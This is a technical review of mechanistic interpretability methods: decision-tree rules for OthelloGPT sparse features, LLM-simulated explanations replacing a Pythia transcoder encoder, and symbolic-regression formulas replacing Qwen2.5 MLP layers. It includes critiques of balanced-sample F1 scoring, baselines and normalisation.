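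The percentages exclude features with fewer than three "on" or three "off" examples. In the layer-0 transcoder, this removed 285 of the 543 features that ever fired, leaving 258. Some of the excluded features matter, because when Zhang removed features, starting with the least active, for as long as the model stayed about as accurate, 291 remained. The same procedure in layer 5 left 800 features, only two of which had an F1 above 0.99.

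According to one decision tree's rule, feature 2307 of the layer-0 transcoder fires as long as nobody has moved to square 27 or square 22, which are two of the four possible opening moves (Zhang numbers the squares from 0 to 35). This rule has an F1 of 1.000. In Zhang's example game, the feature is on from the start and switches off when a player moves to square 27.

A decision tree predicts that feature 1700 of the layer-1 transcoder fires when the board has at least 28 discs and there are fewer than three legal moves, with an F1 of 0.959. The feature's activation climbs from 0.9 at step 27 to 11.0 at step 32, an increase that an on/off tree does not capture. The rule is also a little suspicious because it uses the number of legal moves, which the network has probably not computed by layer 1. The feature may instead respond to something correlated with having few legal moves, such as a nearly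 full board.

### The effect of balanced samples

Zhang built the data for each tree from equal numbers of "on" and "off" examples and doesn't describe any other sample for scoring, so the F1 scores are probably for balanced data. Most features are rarely on, so the same trees could score much lower on ordinary games. The table gives the F1 of two hypothetical trees. The first correctly predicts "on" for 99% of the positions where the feature is on and wrongly predicts it for 1% of the others. For the second, these rates are 90% and 10%.

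| Share of positions where the feature is on | F1 with rates of 99% and 1% | F1 with rates of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.17 | 0.02 |

If a feature fires on 1% of positions, 10,000 positions contain 100 firings. The better tree correctly predicts 99 of them but also wrongly predicts 99 firings among the other 9,900 positions, so its precision is only 50%.

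Zhang's transcoder features are active on an average of about 1% to 3% of tokens in layers 0 to 4, and 7% in layer 5. These are rough estimates, made by dividing the average number of active features by the number that ever fire. Many features must be rarer than this, since those like 2307, which can stay on for much of a game, raise the average. An F1 just above 0.90 on balanced data is therefore weak evidence that a rule describes a typical feature.

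A tree that makes no mistakes has an F1 of 1 on any data, so the simplest rules may well still score highly. But the sample size limits how sure one can be. If a tree raises no false alarms in 1,000 "off" positions, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.3%, which would give an F1 of 0.87 for a feature that is on 1% of the time.

Balanced samples especially inflate the scores of rules that are too broad. If a feature fires at 1% of positions, and a rule is true at all of those and at an equal number of others, its F1 is 0.67 on ordinary data and 0.995 on balanced data. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, proposed a related check for measures of how well a description fits a unit. They made correct descriptions too narrow or too broad and tested whether the score fell. F1 passed, but scores based on a mixture of the most activating inputs and random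 ones failed. Zhang could fix the problem by scoring the existing trees on every position of some unused games, without fitting new ones.

### One tree or a hundred

When a tree fits badly, either the list of facts is incomplete or a single tree can't combine the facts correctly. Zhang tried to separate these causes by also fitting random forests, which each pool the predictions of 100 trees. A forest is too large to read, but it shows whether the facts contain enough information.

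| Which surrogate has an F1 above 0.9 | Transcoder features | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Tree and forest | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Forest only | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| Neither | 13.1% | 20.0% |
| Tree only | 2.7% | 2.0% |

Zhang concludes that missing facts are the main obstacle and that better facts would help more than stronger classifiers. This seems right for the SAEs, but for the transcoders, missing facts and weak classifiers are equally common causes of failure.

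The SAE figures also conflict with the earlier results. They show both a tree and a forest exceeding an F1 of 0.9 for 70% of the features, but in the earlier results only 50% of the analysed SAE features had a tree above 0.90. The two analyses covered almost the same features, so the trees or the test examples must have differed.

A forest's failure doesn't prove that facts are missing, either. Its trees also split on one fact at a time and stop at depth 10, so a single tree and a forest might both fit poorly if a feature fires when a weighted sum of 30 facts passes a threshold. Such a feature is realistic because a transcoder feature is itself a weighted sum with a threshold. As with the raw neurons, nobody tried a surrogate of that form.

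### Interventions in one game

A tree can predict a feature that has no effect on the model's moves, so Zhang ran six experiments that changed features while the model was running. Two of the experiments included a control.

In one case, the opponent had a disc on square 8, and nine features of the layer-4 transcoder had rules about that disc. Setting all nine to zero should make the model behave as if the disc were not the opponent's, in which case a move to square 6 would be legal and moves to squares 2 and 3 would not.

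| Change | Probability of 6 | Probability of 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 25.68% |
| Nine features set to zero | 7.37% | 21.84% |
| Three of them set to zero | 5.55% | 17.48% |
| One unrelated feature set to zero | 0.02% | 26.01% |

The probabilities moved in the expected directions, but the model still gave much higher probability to the moves that were legal on the real board. The same intervention in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect. The control is also weak, because it changed one feature while the main test changed nine. Changing nine unrelated features with similar activations would have been a fairer comparison.

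The other controlled experiment zeroed ten layer-4 SAE features linked to an opponent's disc on square 20. The total probability of four moves that would be legal only without that disc rose from 19.98% to 34.06%, compared with 20.37% in the control. The model gave these illegal moves a probability of 20% even before the intervention, which is odd for a model with an accuracy above 99% and makes the rise harder to interpret.

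All six experiments used the same 32-move game, and Zhang presents them as case studies. They show that some features influence moves in a way that fits their rules, but not how common this is. They also test what a feature does after it fires, not whether the tree correctly predicts when it fires. Testing that would mean changing the game's moves and checking whether the feature switches on or off as the tree predicts.

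### What training on next moves means for the transcoder

In the transcoder experiments, the transcoder had already taken the MLP layer's place, so the results describe this altered network. Whether they also apply to the original depends on how closely the transcoder copies the layer, and Zhang did not train it to do so. The training loss was

−log p(next move) + λ × (number of active features)

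where p is the prediction of the model with the transcoder in place. Unlike an ordinary transcoder's loss, this one has no term for the MLP layer's output. It doesn't even use the original model's predictions, only the moves in the games. The transcoder can therefore do anything that leads the later layers to predict legal moves. If an MLP layer marks flipped discs, for example, and later layers could get the same information in another way, a transcoder that never marks flipped discs might have an equally low loss.

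*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that in GPT-2 small, SAEs trained to match the model's final output caused much larger errors in all the later layers than ordinary SAEs with a similar effect on the model's loss. Two SAEs trained this way from different random seeds also learned quite different features, while ordinary SAEs learned similar ones. Adding a penalty for errors in later layers, which Zhang's loss lacks, made the features consistent and brought the later activations much closer to the original model's.

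Zhang argues that because accuracy hardly changes, the remaining unreadable features must reflect the model's own representations. This doesn't follow, since a network can predict the same moves from different internal vectors. The features also depend on the details of training. One layer-2 transcoder feature, which detects an almost full board, has 29 duplicates. An optimiser setting that Zhang rejected would have left fewer features alive and lowered accuracy by about a percentage point. Measuring the FVU between the transcoder's output and the MLP layer's would show how closely the transcoder copies the layer, and measuring accuracy with the layer deleted would show how much the model's accuracy depends on it.

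### Do sparse features remove a ceiling?

Zhang writes that superposition limited trees for raw neurons to an R² of about 0.8, and that sparse features remove this limit because trees for them reach an F1 above 0.99. The two studies that produced these scores differ in almost every respect.

| | Raw neurons | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 8 × 8 | 6 × 6 |
| Layers and width of the model | 8 layers, width 512 | 6 layers, width 128 |
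| Input facts | 320 | about 700, with move history |
| Maximum depth of the main trees | 4 | 10 |
| Main measure | R² | F1, probably on balanced samples |

A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, 64 times as many as a tree of depth 4. The change of measure also matters, because an R² of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.99 could describe the same quality of fit. Suppose a feature is on in 10% of positions, and its activation when on is spread evenly between 0.9 and 11, the range Zhang observed for feature 1700. A rule that predicts every firing correctly, and predicts the average active value for each one, has an F1 of 1 and an R² of 0.79.

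There was also probably no ceiling. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* does not report one, and it counts neurons with scores above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. In 2024, an earlier group had already found 610 raw neurons that detected legal-move patterns with an F1 above 0.99. Among the sparse features that Zhang analysed across all six layers, only 410 of the 5,725 transcoder features (7%) and 940 of the 6,913 SAE features (14%) scored that high.

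Sparse features may still be easier to describe. Fitting the same trees to the 512 neurons in each MLP layer of the 6 × 6 model, with the same facts and scoring, would test this directly. Without that comparison, it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from sparsity.

### Why the two studies disagree about layers

The trees fit raw neurons best in layers 5 and 6 of a model whose last layer is 7, while Zhang's near-perfect fits are most common in layer 0. Part of this conflict arises because the two models have different numbers of layers. Zhang's layer 5 is the last in its network, like the layer 7 that the raw-neuron study left out of its replacement test. Layers 5 and 6 of the larger model probably correspond most closely to Zhang's layer 4, where the share of transcoder features above 0.90 is higher than in layer 3.

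Another possible reason is that the trees were given different facts about the moves, which early layers work with directly. Zhang's trees can use the six latest moves, while the raw-neuron trees could use only the latest one. However, this can't explain all of the good fits in early layers. Discs never leave an Othello board, so "nobody has moved to square 16" means the same as "square 16 is empty", which the raw-neuron trees could also use.

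The explanation most favourable to Zhang's approach is that early layers spread simple facts across many neurons. The raw-neuron study interpreted its results this way, suggesting that layers 0 to 4 build a distributed representation of the board. A transcoder could gather such a fact into one feature that a short rule would fit.

In later layers, sparse features could have the opposite effect. A neuron that detects one or two ways of capturing from a square needs only a small tree. A feature for "this move is legal" is easier to describe, but its tree has to check for captures in up to eight directions. Zhang's facts include summaries of the legal moves, such as their number, but apparently not whether each move is legal. Adding the legality of each move might turn some of the worst-fitting features into the simplest ones, but the trees would then not show how the network computes legality.

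### Rules for sparse features in other work

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) started instead from a list of board facts and looked for SAE features that matched them, in the 8 × 8 Othello model and in a similar model trained on chess games. Their coverage score is the best F1 that any single feature achieves for each fact, averaged over the facts. Their board reconstruction score uses every feature that indicates some fact with at least 95% precision, and measures how well these features together recover the board.

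| Source of the predictions | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAE, model with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The gap between coverage and reconstruction can arise when each feature captures only part of a fact about the board. For example, if three features each fire in a different third of the positions where a certain square is mine, and never otherwise, each has an F1 of only 0.5 for that fact, but together they recover it perfectly. Many SAE features seem to respond to a combination of facts rather than to a single disc, and trees suit such features. The model with random weights is a useful baseline that Zhang's study lacks.

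SAE design matters too. Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal moves in OthelloGPT from how much its activations changed between turns. With the raw residual stream, an illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68% of the time. The best of eight SAE designs raised this to about 75%, but only some of the eight did better than the raw activations.

Text can't be described completely by a list of facts, as an Othello board can, so rules about text need a different vocabulary. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to describe SAE features of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B in a small formal language. Its basic parts are exact strings, forms of a word and categories of meaning. A description might be "a time followed by 'p.m.'". These descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary sentences and more consistent. Given different text samples for the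 same feature, the method produced identical descriptions 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two methods that used ordinary sentences. Features in later layers needed longer and more abstract descriptions, which resembles Zhang's trend.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derived rules from the model's weights. They trained SAEs on the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 small and calculated which pairs of input features would activate each output feature. For example, one first-layer feature activates on "then" if "If" came earlier. About 100 such rules per feature describe most of the features well, though that is a lot to read. The fit was again worse in later layers. They scored each feature on equal numbers of its strongest activations and inputs that didn't activate it, so these F1 scores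 share the weakness of balanced samples and also ignore weak activations.

Some of Friedman and colleagues' rules depend on what is missing from the text. One feature seems to fire at the end of web addresses, but it fires more weakly if "twitter" appeared earlier, because that word draws attention away from the rest of the address. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would miss this. To check rules of this kind, they added the distracting word one to four times to texts that normally activate a feature. The activation fell further with each copy.

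## Written explanations in place of a transcoder's encoder

Ordinary language is the richest vocabulary for rules about text. Paulo and Belrose tested whether English sentences could replace part of an MLP layer's computation in a running network. One language model wrote a sentence about when each transcoder feature fires, and another predicted the activations from those sentences. The network did about as well with these predictions as with the layer's output set to zero, mainly because the explanations described far more text than the features fire on.

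### Simulation as a test of explanations

The method grew out of a way to score explanations. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), GPT-4 received the 20 passages, out of 50,000, that activated a neuron most strongly, and summarised what they had in common. Then, as the simulator, GPT-4 used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. According to OpenAI's announcement, the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, but more than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

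Correlation ignores scale, so predictions that are all ten times too large can still have a perfect score. Bills and colleagues also tried a stricter test, ablation scoring, which puts the simulated activations of one neuron back into the network:

score = 1 − D_simulated / D_mean

Here D is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric measure based on KL divergence) between the changed model's predictions and the original's, and D_mean is the value of D when the neuron always outputs its mean. A score of 1 means the predictions stay the same, and 0 means the simulation is no better than the mean. This test took a lot of compute, so the paper mostly used correlation, which tracked the score reasonably well. The test also changed only one neuron at a time, so it couldn't measure how errors add up across a layer.

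Even the highest-scoring explanations were often wrong about when a neuron activates. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations of 300 sampled neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8, on new sentences. On average, only 64% of the sentences that matched an explanation activated the neuron, and only 50% of the sentences that activated the neuron matched its explanation. Within this group, F1 had almost no correlation with the simulation score (−0.1).

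Huang and colleagues trace the discrepancy to the test sample, which had five strongly activating passages and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "2000 and 2001". If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the five random passages have about a 0.05% chance of exposing the error.

### Sentences in place of the encoder

Paulo and Belrose extended the test from one neuron to a whole layer of features. They trained a skip transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of which are active on each token, to replace the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. They then kept the decoder and replaced the encoder.

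The explanations came from the pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). In its main version, Llama 3.1 70B receives 40 short passages that activate a feature, with the activating tokens marked, and describes the pattern. Explanations based on only the strongest activations are better at excluding text that doesn't activate the feature, but they miss many weak activations. Explanations based on passages from the whole range of activations cover more cases but are sometimes too broad.

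A smaller model, Llama 3 Instruct 8B, acted as the simulator. For each feature, it received the explanation and a passage of text, and rated how well the last token fit the explanation from 0 to 9. Paulo and Belrose averaged the ten possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the simulator assigned to it. If the simulator assigns a probability of 90% to 0 and 10% to 5, the prediction is 0.5.

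After rescaling the predictions, they kept the 32 largest, passed them through the decoder and measured the loss on the next token. Each passage required 32,768 predictions for a single token, so 10,000 passages required about 327 million. They rewrote only one layer because they expected rewriting all of them to make the model unusable.

### Quantile normalisation

The raw predictions were much too high. A real feature is off on almost every token, but a weighted average of ratings is above zero whenever the simulator gives any probability to a nonzero rating. The simulator also predicted high activations too often, by several orders of magnitude.

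Quantile normalisation replaces each prediction with the real activation of the same rank. If s is the simulator's prediction for a feature, the rescaled activation is

z = F_true⁻¹(F_pred(s))

F_pred(s) is the share of the simulator's predictions for that feature that are at or below s. F_true⁻¹ converts this share into the activation at the same quantile of the feature's real distribution.

Suppose a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens. A prediction higher than 99% of the others becomes 0, because 99.9% of the real activations are 0. A prediction higher than 99.95% of the others becomes the feature's median nonzero activation, because it falls halfway through the top 0.1%. The method corrects how often each feature fires and how strongly, but it can't correct the order of the predictions. If the simulator ranks the wrong tokens highest, those tokens get the large activations.

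Paulo and Belrose estimated the real distribution from 10 million tokens but had the resources to make predictions for only 10,000 passages. The average feature is active on one token in 1,024, so the cutoff between on and off depends on the ten or so highest predictions. With 1,000 passages, the cutoff depends on about one prediction, and the rewritten model did much worse.

### What the replacement did to the model

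Pythia's developers saved copies of the model throughout its training, so damage to the model can be expressed as lost training. With the transcoder and its real encoder, the model's loss matched that of a copy trained on about 25% of the data. Predicting all the features from explanations lowered this to 10–15%, about the same as setting the MLP's output to zero. Without quantile normalisation, the model was as bad as one that had barely trained. These percentages are rough because the loss of the saved copies didn't fall steadily. A similar experiment with an SAE on the residual stream also gave a result close to its zero baseline.

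Paulo and Belrose also replaced only some of the features, leaving the rest with their real activations. When they chose the features with the best-scoring explanations, the loss was slightly lower than when they set the same share of features to zero. When they chose features at random, the loss was higher than with zeroing. Without normalisation, they couldn't replace even 20% of the features without hurting the model's performance.

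Which features count as "best-scoring" is partly luck. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored explanations of SAE features in the same model using different random samples of text. Stable differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variance in detection scores, and the top ten features in one sample had no reliable overlap with the top ten in another. The scores in Paulo and Belrose's experiment were still somewhat informative, because features with higher scores had fewer errors of both kinds.

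It may seem odd that a prediction can be worse than nothing, but a simple calculation shows how. Suppose that a feature is on for a share p of tokens and adds a vector of length 1 whenever it is on. After normalisation, the predicted feature is also on for a share p of tokens. If a share s of its predicted firings are real, the missed firings contribute p(1 − s) to the mean squared error and the false ones contribute the same amount, for a total of

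2p(1 − s)

Setting the feature to zero gives an error of p, so the prediction is better only if more than half of the predicted firings are real. With s = 0.4, the prediction's error is 1.2p.

A weaker correction would avoid this. If every predicted firing had strength s instead of 1, the error would be p(1 − s²), or 0.84p in the same example, which is never worse than predicting zero. Quantile normalisation restores activations to full strength even when the simulator is usually wrong. The calculation treats features as independent and uses squared error instead of loss, but it suggests that the same explanations could have done somewhat better with a weaker rescaling, which Paulo and Belrose did not try.

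The baseline is also ambiguous, because the paper describes it both as zeroing the MLP's output and as zeroing the transcoder's features. These differ for a skip transcoder, which still outputs W_skip x + b_dec when every feature is off. If the baseline removed the skip matrix and the rewritten layer kept it, the explanations did worse than the tie suggests.

### The arithmetic of false positives

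Paulo and Belrose attribute the failure mainly to the simulator's low specificity. Specificity is the share of inactive features that the simulator correctly predicts to be inactive. On each token, 32,736 of the 32,768 features are inactive, so even a small error rate produces many false positives. The last column assumes the simulator also finds all 32 active features.

| Specificity | Features wrongly predicted active | Share of predicted features that are really active |
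|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

At 99% specificity, there are about 320 false positives, ten times the number of features that are really active. The observed specificity was only about 80%. Quantile normalisation sets most of the false positives to zero, but it also removes many correct predictions. Keeping exactly 32 features doesn't solve the problem either, because the right ones have to outrank thousands of wrong ones.

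The problem grows with the number of features. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, ran a companion test on an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, in which about 50 of 131,000 features were active per token. The simulator correctly classified 90% of the inactive features but predicted that the other 13,000 or so were active. Raising the threshold didn't help, because the roughly 170 features with a predicted probability above 99.9% hardly ever included an active one.

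### Why good explanations fail together

The usual tests don't expose this problem because, like Zhang's balanced samples of Othello positions, they contain far too many activating cases. Paulo and Belrose computed detection scores from 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. An explanation with 90% sensitivity (another name for recall) and 80% specificity would be 85% accurate on this test. But if every explanation were that good, fewer than one in 200 of the features predicted to be active in the network would actually be active.

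The sample is also small. With 100 inactive passages, an explanation with a specificity of only 99% has a 37% chance of producing no false positives. Random passages are also easy to classify, since most are unrelated to the feature.

Some explanations are so broad that these errors are inevitable. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues show one that begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which fits almost any noun but has a detection score of 0.68.

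Errors also tend to be correlated across features, because an explanation can be accurate without distinguishing its feature from others. If 20 features have the explanation "plural nouns", a simulator will rate all 20 the same on any given token, even if each fires in a different context. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 SAE features that people had labelled in two small language models and found that 82% shared their label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 of the 722, though these came from many different layers. The labels averaged only three words, so full-sentence explanations may overlap less.

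McCann proposes a test that compares each feature with those that fire on similar text. The judge sees one passage that activates only the target feature and one that activates only its neighbour, and picks the one that better fits the explanation. An explanation that fits both features equally well would score about 50%. Paulo and Belrose recommend similar contrasts for writing explanations, though neither paper tests how much these contrasts would help.

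### Stronger models and better explanations

Llama 3 8B is a weak simulator by 2026 standards, so a stronger model might succeed. EleutherAI's companion test gives some evidence on this. It included every active feature but only 1,000 inactive ones, which makes the task much easier than a full replacement.

| Simulator or added information | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.42 | 0.24 |
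| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, given each explanation's detection score | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Using the larger model helped only slightly. Giving the smaller model information about how reliable each explanation was helped more, presumably because it could then give less weight to the bad ones. The fine-tuned model used explanations based on the strongest activations. With these explanations, the ordinary 8B model had a sensitivity of 0.34. Fine-tuning improved specificity but made the model miss more active features.

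Predicting how strongly a feature fires was even harder. Even for features known to be active, the predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real activations. However, keeping only the strongest 20% of the active features, at their real values, gave a KL divergence of the same order of magnitude as the full SAE. A simulator may therefore not need to find every weak activation, as long as it avoids false positives.

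The small calibration sample is a better explanation for the tie with the zero baseline, and may partly account for it. When Paulo and Belrose took the real distribution of activations from the test passages, the rewritten model did better than the zero baseline. This gave the normaliser information about how often each feature fired in those passages, though not where. They expect that 100,000 calibration passages would have a similar effect, but they lacked the compute to test this. Beating zero would still be a weak result, since the transcoder itself had already degraded the model as much as losing three-quarters of its training data would.

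Later work has mostly tried to improve the explanations. *SAGE* (2025) uses an agent that proposes several explanations for each feature, tests them on the model and revises them. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write explanations, using the features' activations as feedback. For each candidate explanation, another model wrote several texts that fit it, and the candidate's score was the feature's highest activation on those texts. The explainer then learned to prefer high-scoring candidates to plausible ones that scored lower.

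This made the explanations much more specific. For one feature of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's default explanation mentioned web development and programming syntax, while SAEExplainer's named the Dart programming language and one of its libraries. A text written from the first explanation didn't activate the feature, but one written from the second activated it strongly. In one of the two layers tested, the default explanations scored 21 out of 100 on whether such texts activate the right feature, those by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 40, and SAEExplainer's scored 46.

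These gains are directly relevant to the weakness that Paulo and Belrose found, and they show that better explainers matter. But training on the highest activation among several texts rewards explanations that are too narrow, because one strong example is enough to earn a high reward. The scores measure features one at a time, so they don't show whether specificity is close to 99.9% across a whole layer.

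Some features may also be hard to describe in words, however good the writer. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tested explanations of features in a vision model and found that example images predicted activations better than descriptions by GPT-5.6-Terra did. Visual features are probably harder to put into words than features of text, but giving the simulator examples as well as a sentence would still be worth trying in language models. This might improve fidelity, but the surrogate would then depend on patterns in the examples that nobody had stated.

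### Text that describes a single activation

Longer text can preserve much more of an activation if the model writing it has access to the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe a residual stream vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The rebuilt vectors had an FVU of 0.2 to 0.4.

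This is much better than Paulo and Belrose's result, but it measures something different. Their sentences are general rules, written once for each feature, and the simulator has to apply them to new text. A natural language autoencoder writes a new description for every activation after the original network has computed it. Its result therefore shows that text can carry much of the information in an activation, but doesn't give a rule for how the network produces that activation.

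A written explanation can be false even when it yields a good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that a description of a passage about a dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) attributes such errors to the training signal, which rewards any wording that helps rebuild the vector, whether or not the passage supports it.

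### How much of the work the simulator does

The simulator starts from the text, so it has to work out everything that Pythia's earlier layers had already computed for the original encoder. This is easy for features tied to particular words, but other features have no simple description in terms of the input. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. Its effect is easy to describe, but predicting when it fires requires predicting when such words are likely to come next.

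A successful replacement would therefore need careful interpretation. Llama 3 8B has about 50 times as many parameters as Pythia-160M, and nobody can read its computation from the explanation in its prompt. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, warns that a high simulation score may reflect the simulator's skill at finding patterns rather than the quality of the description. A useful control would give the simulator shuffled explanations. If the network worked almost as well with those, the original explanations would be contributing little to its performance.

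## Symbolic equations in place of MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B

A formula can replace part of a network without a second language model to interpret it, which avoids a major weakness of written explanations. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) replaced up to ten of the 28 MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with sets of formulas. Replacing one layer raised perplexity from 10.79 to 11.24. This is only slightly better than removing the layer, and the variables in the formulas have no known meaning.

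### How symbolic regression finds a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a formula and fits its constants, while ordinary regression fits only the constants in a formula that a researcher has already chosen. The software library SymTorch records the inputs and outputs of part of a network and passes them to PySR, a symbolic regression program.

PySR represents each formula as a tree of variables, constants and operations, and measures its complexity by counting the nodes, so x + 2 has a complexity of 3. It keeps several populations of formulas and repeats three steps in each:

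- It draws a few formulas at random and usually picks the one with the best combination of accuracy and simplicity.
- It copies the winner and changes the copy, either by altering, adding or removing a node or by swapping branches with another formula.
- It keeps or rejects the result with a probability that depends on how good the new formula is.

From time to time, it also simplifies formulas, adjusts their constants and moves some of them between populations. The output is a list of the most accurate formulas found at different levels of complexity. To recommend one, PySR calculates how much each formula improves on the next simpler one:

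score = log(previous loss / new loss) / added complexity

The table shows the end of one such list, without scale factors and added constants. The data came from a network that predicts how particles move under an inverse-square force. m₂ is the other particle's mass, r is the distance to it, and Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical separations.

| Complexity | Formula | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
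| 12 | Δx / r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | m₂ Δx / r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m₂ (Δx + Δy) / r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m₂ (Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

PySR picks the formula with complexity 18. It has the right form, because Δx/r³ is the horizontal part of a force of size 1/r².

### Why the physics cases work

The variables in this formula had known meanings because the researchers supplied the separations, distance, masses and charges. The network's design also gave the output a meaning. One MLP computes a message for each pair of particles, and another turns the sum of a particle's messages into its acceleration. Forces also add up, so if the particles move in two dimensions and each message has only two numbers, an accurate network's messages must be linear combinations of the forces.

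With two-number messages, PySR found the correct form for all eight message components tested, two for each of four force laws, though some formulas had small flaws, such as a missing coordinate. With 100-number messages, it succeeded for only four of eight, although the network predicted accelerations about as accurately. Success therefore depended on how the network represented the forces, not just on how well it predicted accelerations.

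Another of the paper's examples, the Lorenz system, is closer to the language-model experiment. The system is a set of three equations that produce chaotic motion. Tan and colleagues gave a network ten measurements, each a mixture of the system's three variables, and trained it to compress them to three numbers and predict how those change. The formulas that replaced the network's MLP explained 99.8% of the variance in the measurements' rates of change. But the network's three numbers were themselves mixtures of the true variables, so the formulas are long sums of products, with no simple counterpart to the true expression 10(y − x). Someone who didn't already know the Lorenz equations would have trouble recognising them in the formulas.

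### From 1,536 dimensions to eight formulas

Each MLP layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B takes in 1,536 numbers, passes them through 8,960 gated neurons and outputs another 1,536 numbers. The cost of symbolic regression grows exponentially with the number of input variables, and every output needs its own formula, so the researchers first shrank both ends of the layer. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The replacement layer computes

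z = P_inᵀ (x − x̄)

ŷ = ȳ + P_out g(z)

where x̄ and ȳ are the average input and output. P_in contains 32 input directions, so z has 32 numbers. The function g consists of eight formulas, each of which uses these numbers to predict one output component, and P_out converts the eight predictions back into a vector of 1,536 numbers. The original layer has about 41 million weights, while P_in and P_out together have about 61,000.

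PySR could build formulas from addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines and exponentials. It fitted each layer's formulas to 6,000 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the researchers measured perplexity on other text from the same collection.

They compared the formulas with two alternatives. In the PCA-only condition, the original MLP still runs, but its input is first reduced to 32 components and rebuilt, and its output is reduced to eight. In the skip condition, the MLP is removed. They ranked the layers by how much damage replacing each one alone did, and replaced the least damaging first.

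### What the equations recover

The table gives the increase in perplexity. The last column shows how much of the damage from skipping the layers the formulas avoid.

| Layers replaced | Formulas | PCA only | Skip | Damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 | 21% |
| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 | 27% |
| 5 | 3.415 | 4.274 | 4.555 | 25% |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 | 31% |
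| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 | 52% |

Perplexity grows exponentially with loss, which explains most of the formulas' apparent improvement as they replace more layers. Measured by loss, they avoid 21% of the damage from removing one layer, 25% for seven and 34% for ten. In a test on three evenly spaced layers (7, 14 and 21), they avoided about half of the damage in both loss and perplexity. Perplexity rose by 3.14 with the formulas and by 6.97 with the layers removed.

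Some of this benefit may come from ȳ alone. The comparison doesn't include mean ablation, so it is unclear how much the formulas contribute. The skip condition is also ambiguous. Tan and colleagues describe it as replacing the MLP with an identity function, "effectively removing the layer". A literal identity function would add a rescaled copy of the residual stream to itself, whereas removing the layer would add nothing.

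### Is the dimension cut the main limit?

The researchers conclude that most of the damage comes from reducing the dimensions with PCA, not from the formulas. With up to three layers replaced, perplexity is almost the same with the formulas as with PCA alone. When each of the 28 layers was replaced separately, the formulas did slightly better than PCA alone in 14 layers and worse in the other 14. For layers 2 to 26, replacing a single layer with formulas increased perplexity by between 0.44 and 1.26.

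In layer 0, the dimension cut raises perplexity by 90 and the formulas raise it by 107, so the cut still accounts for most of the increase. In layer 1, the formulas are clearly the problem. The cut raises perplexity by only 4.8, but the formulas raise it by 1,982, an increase in loss of about 5.2 nats per token. One possible cause is the massive activations that early MLP layers write. Formulas fitted to 6,000 random tokens could easily get such rare, huge values wrong, and a reciprocal or an exponential can produce enormous outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

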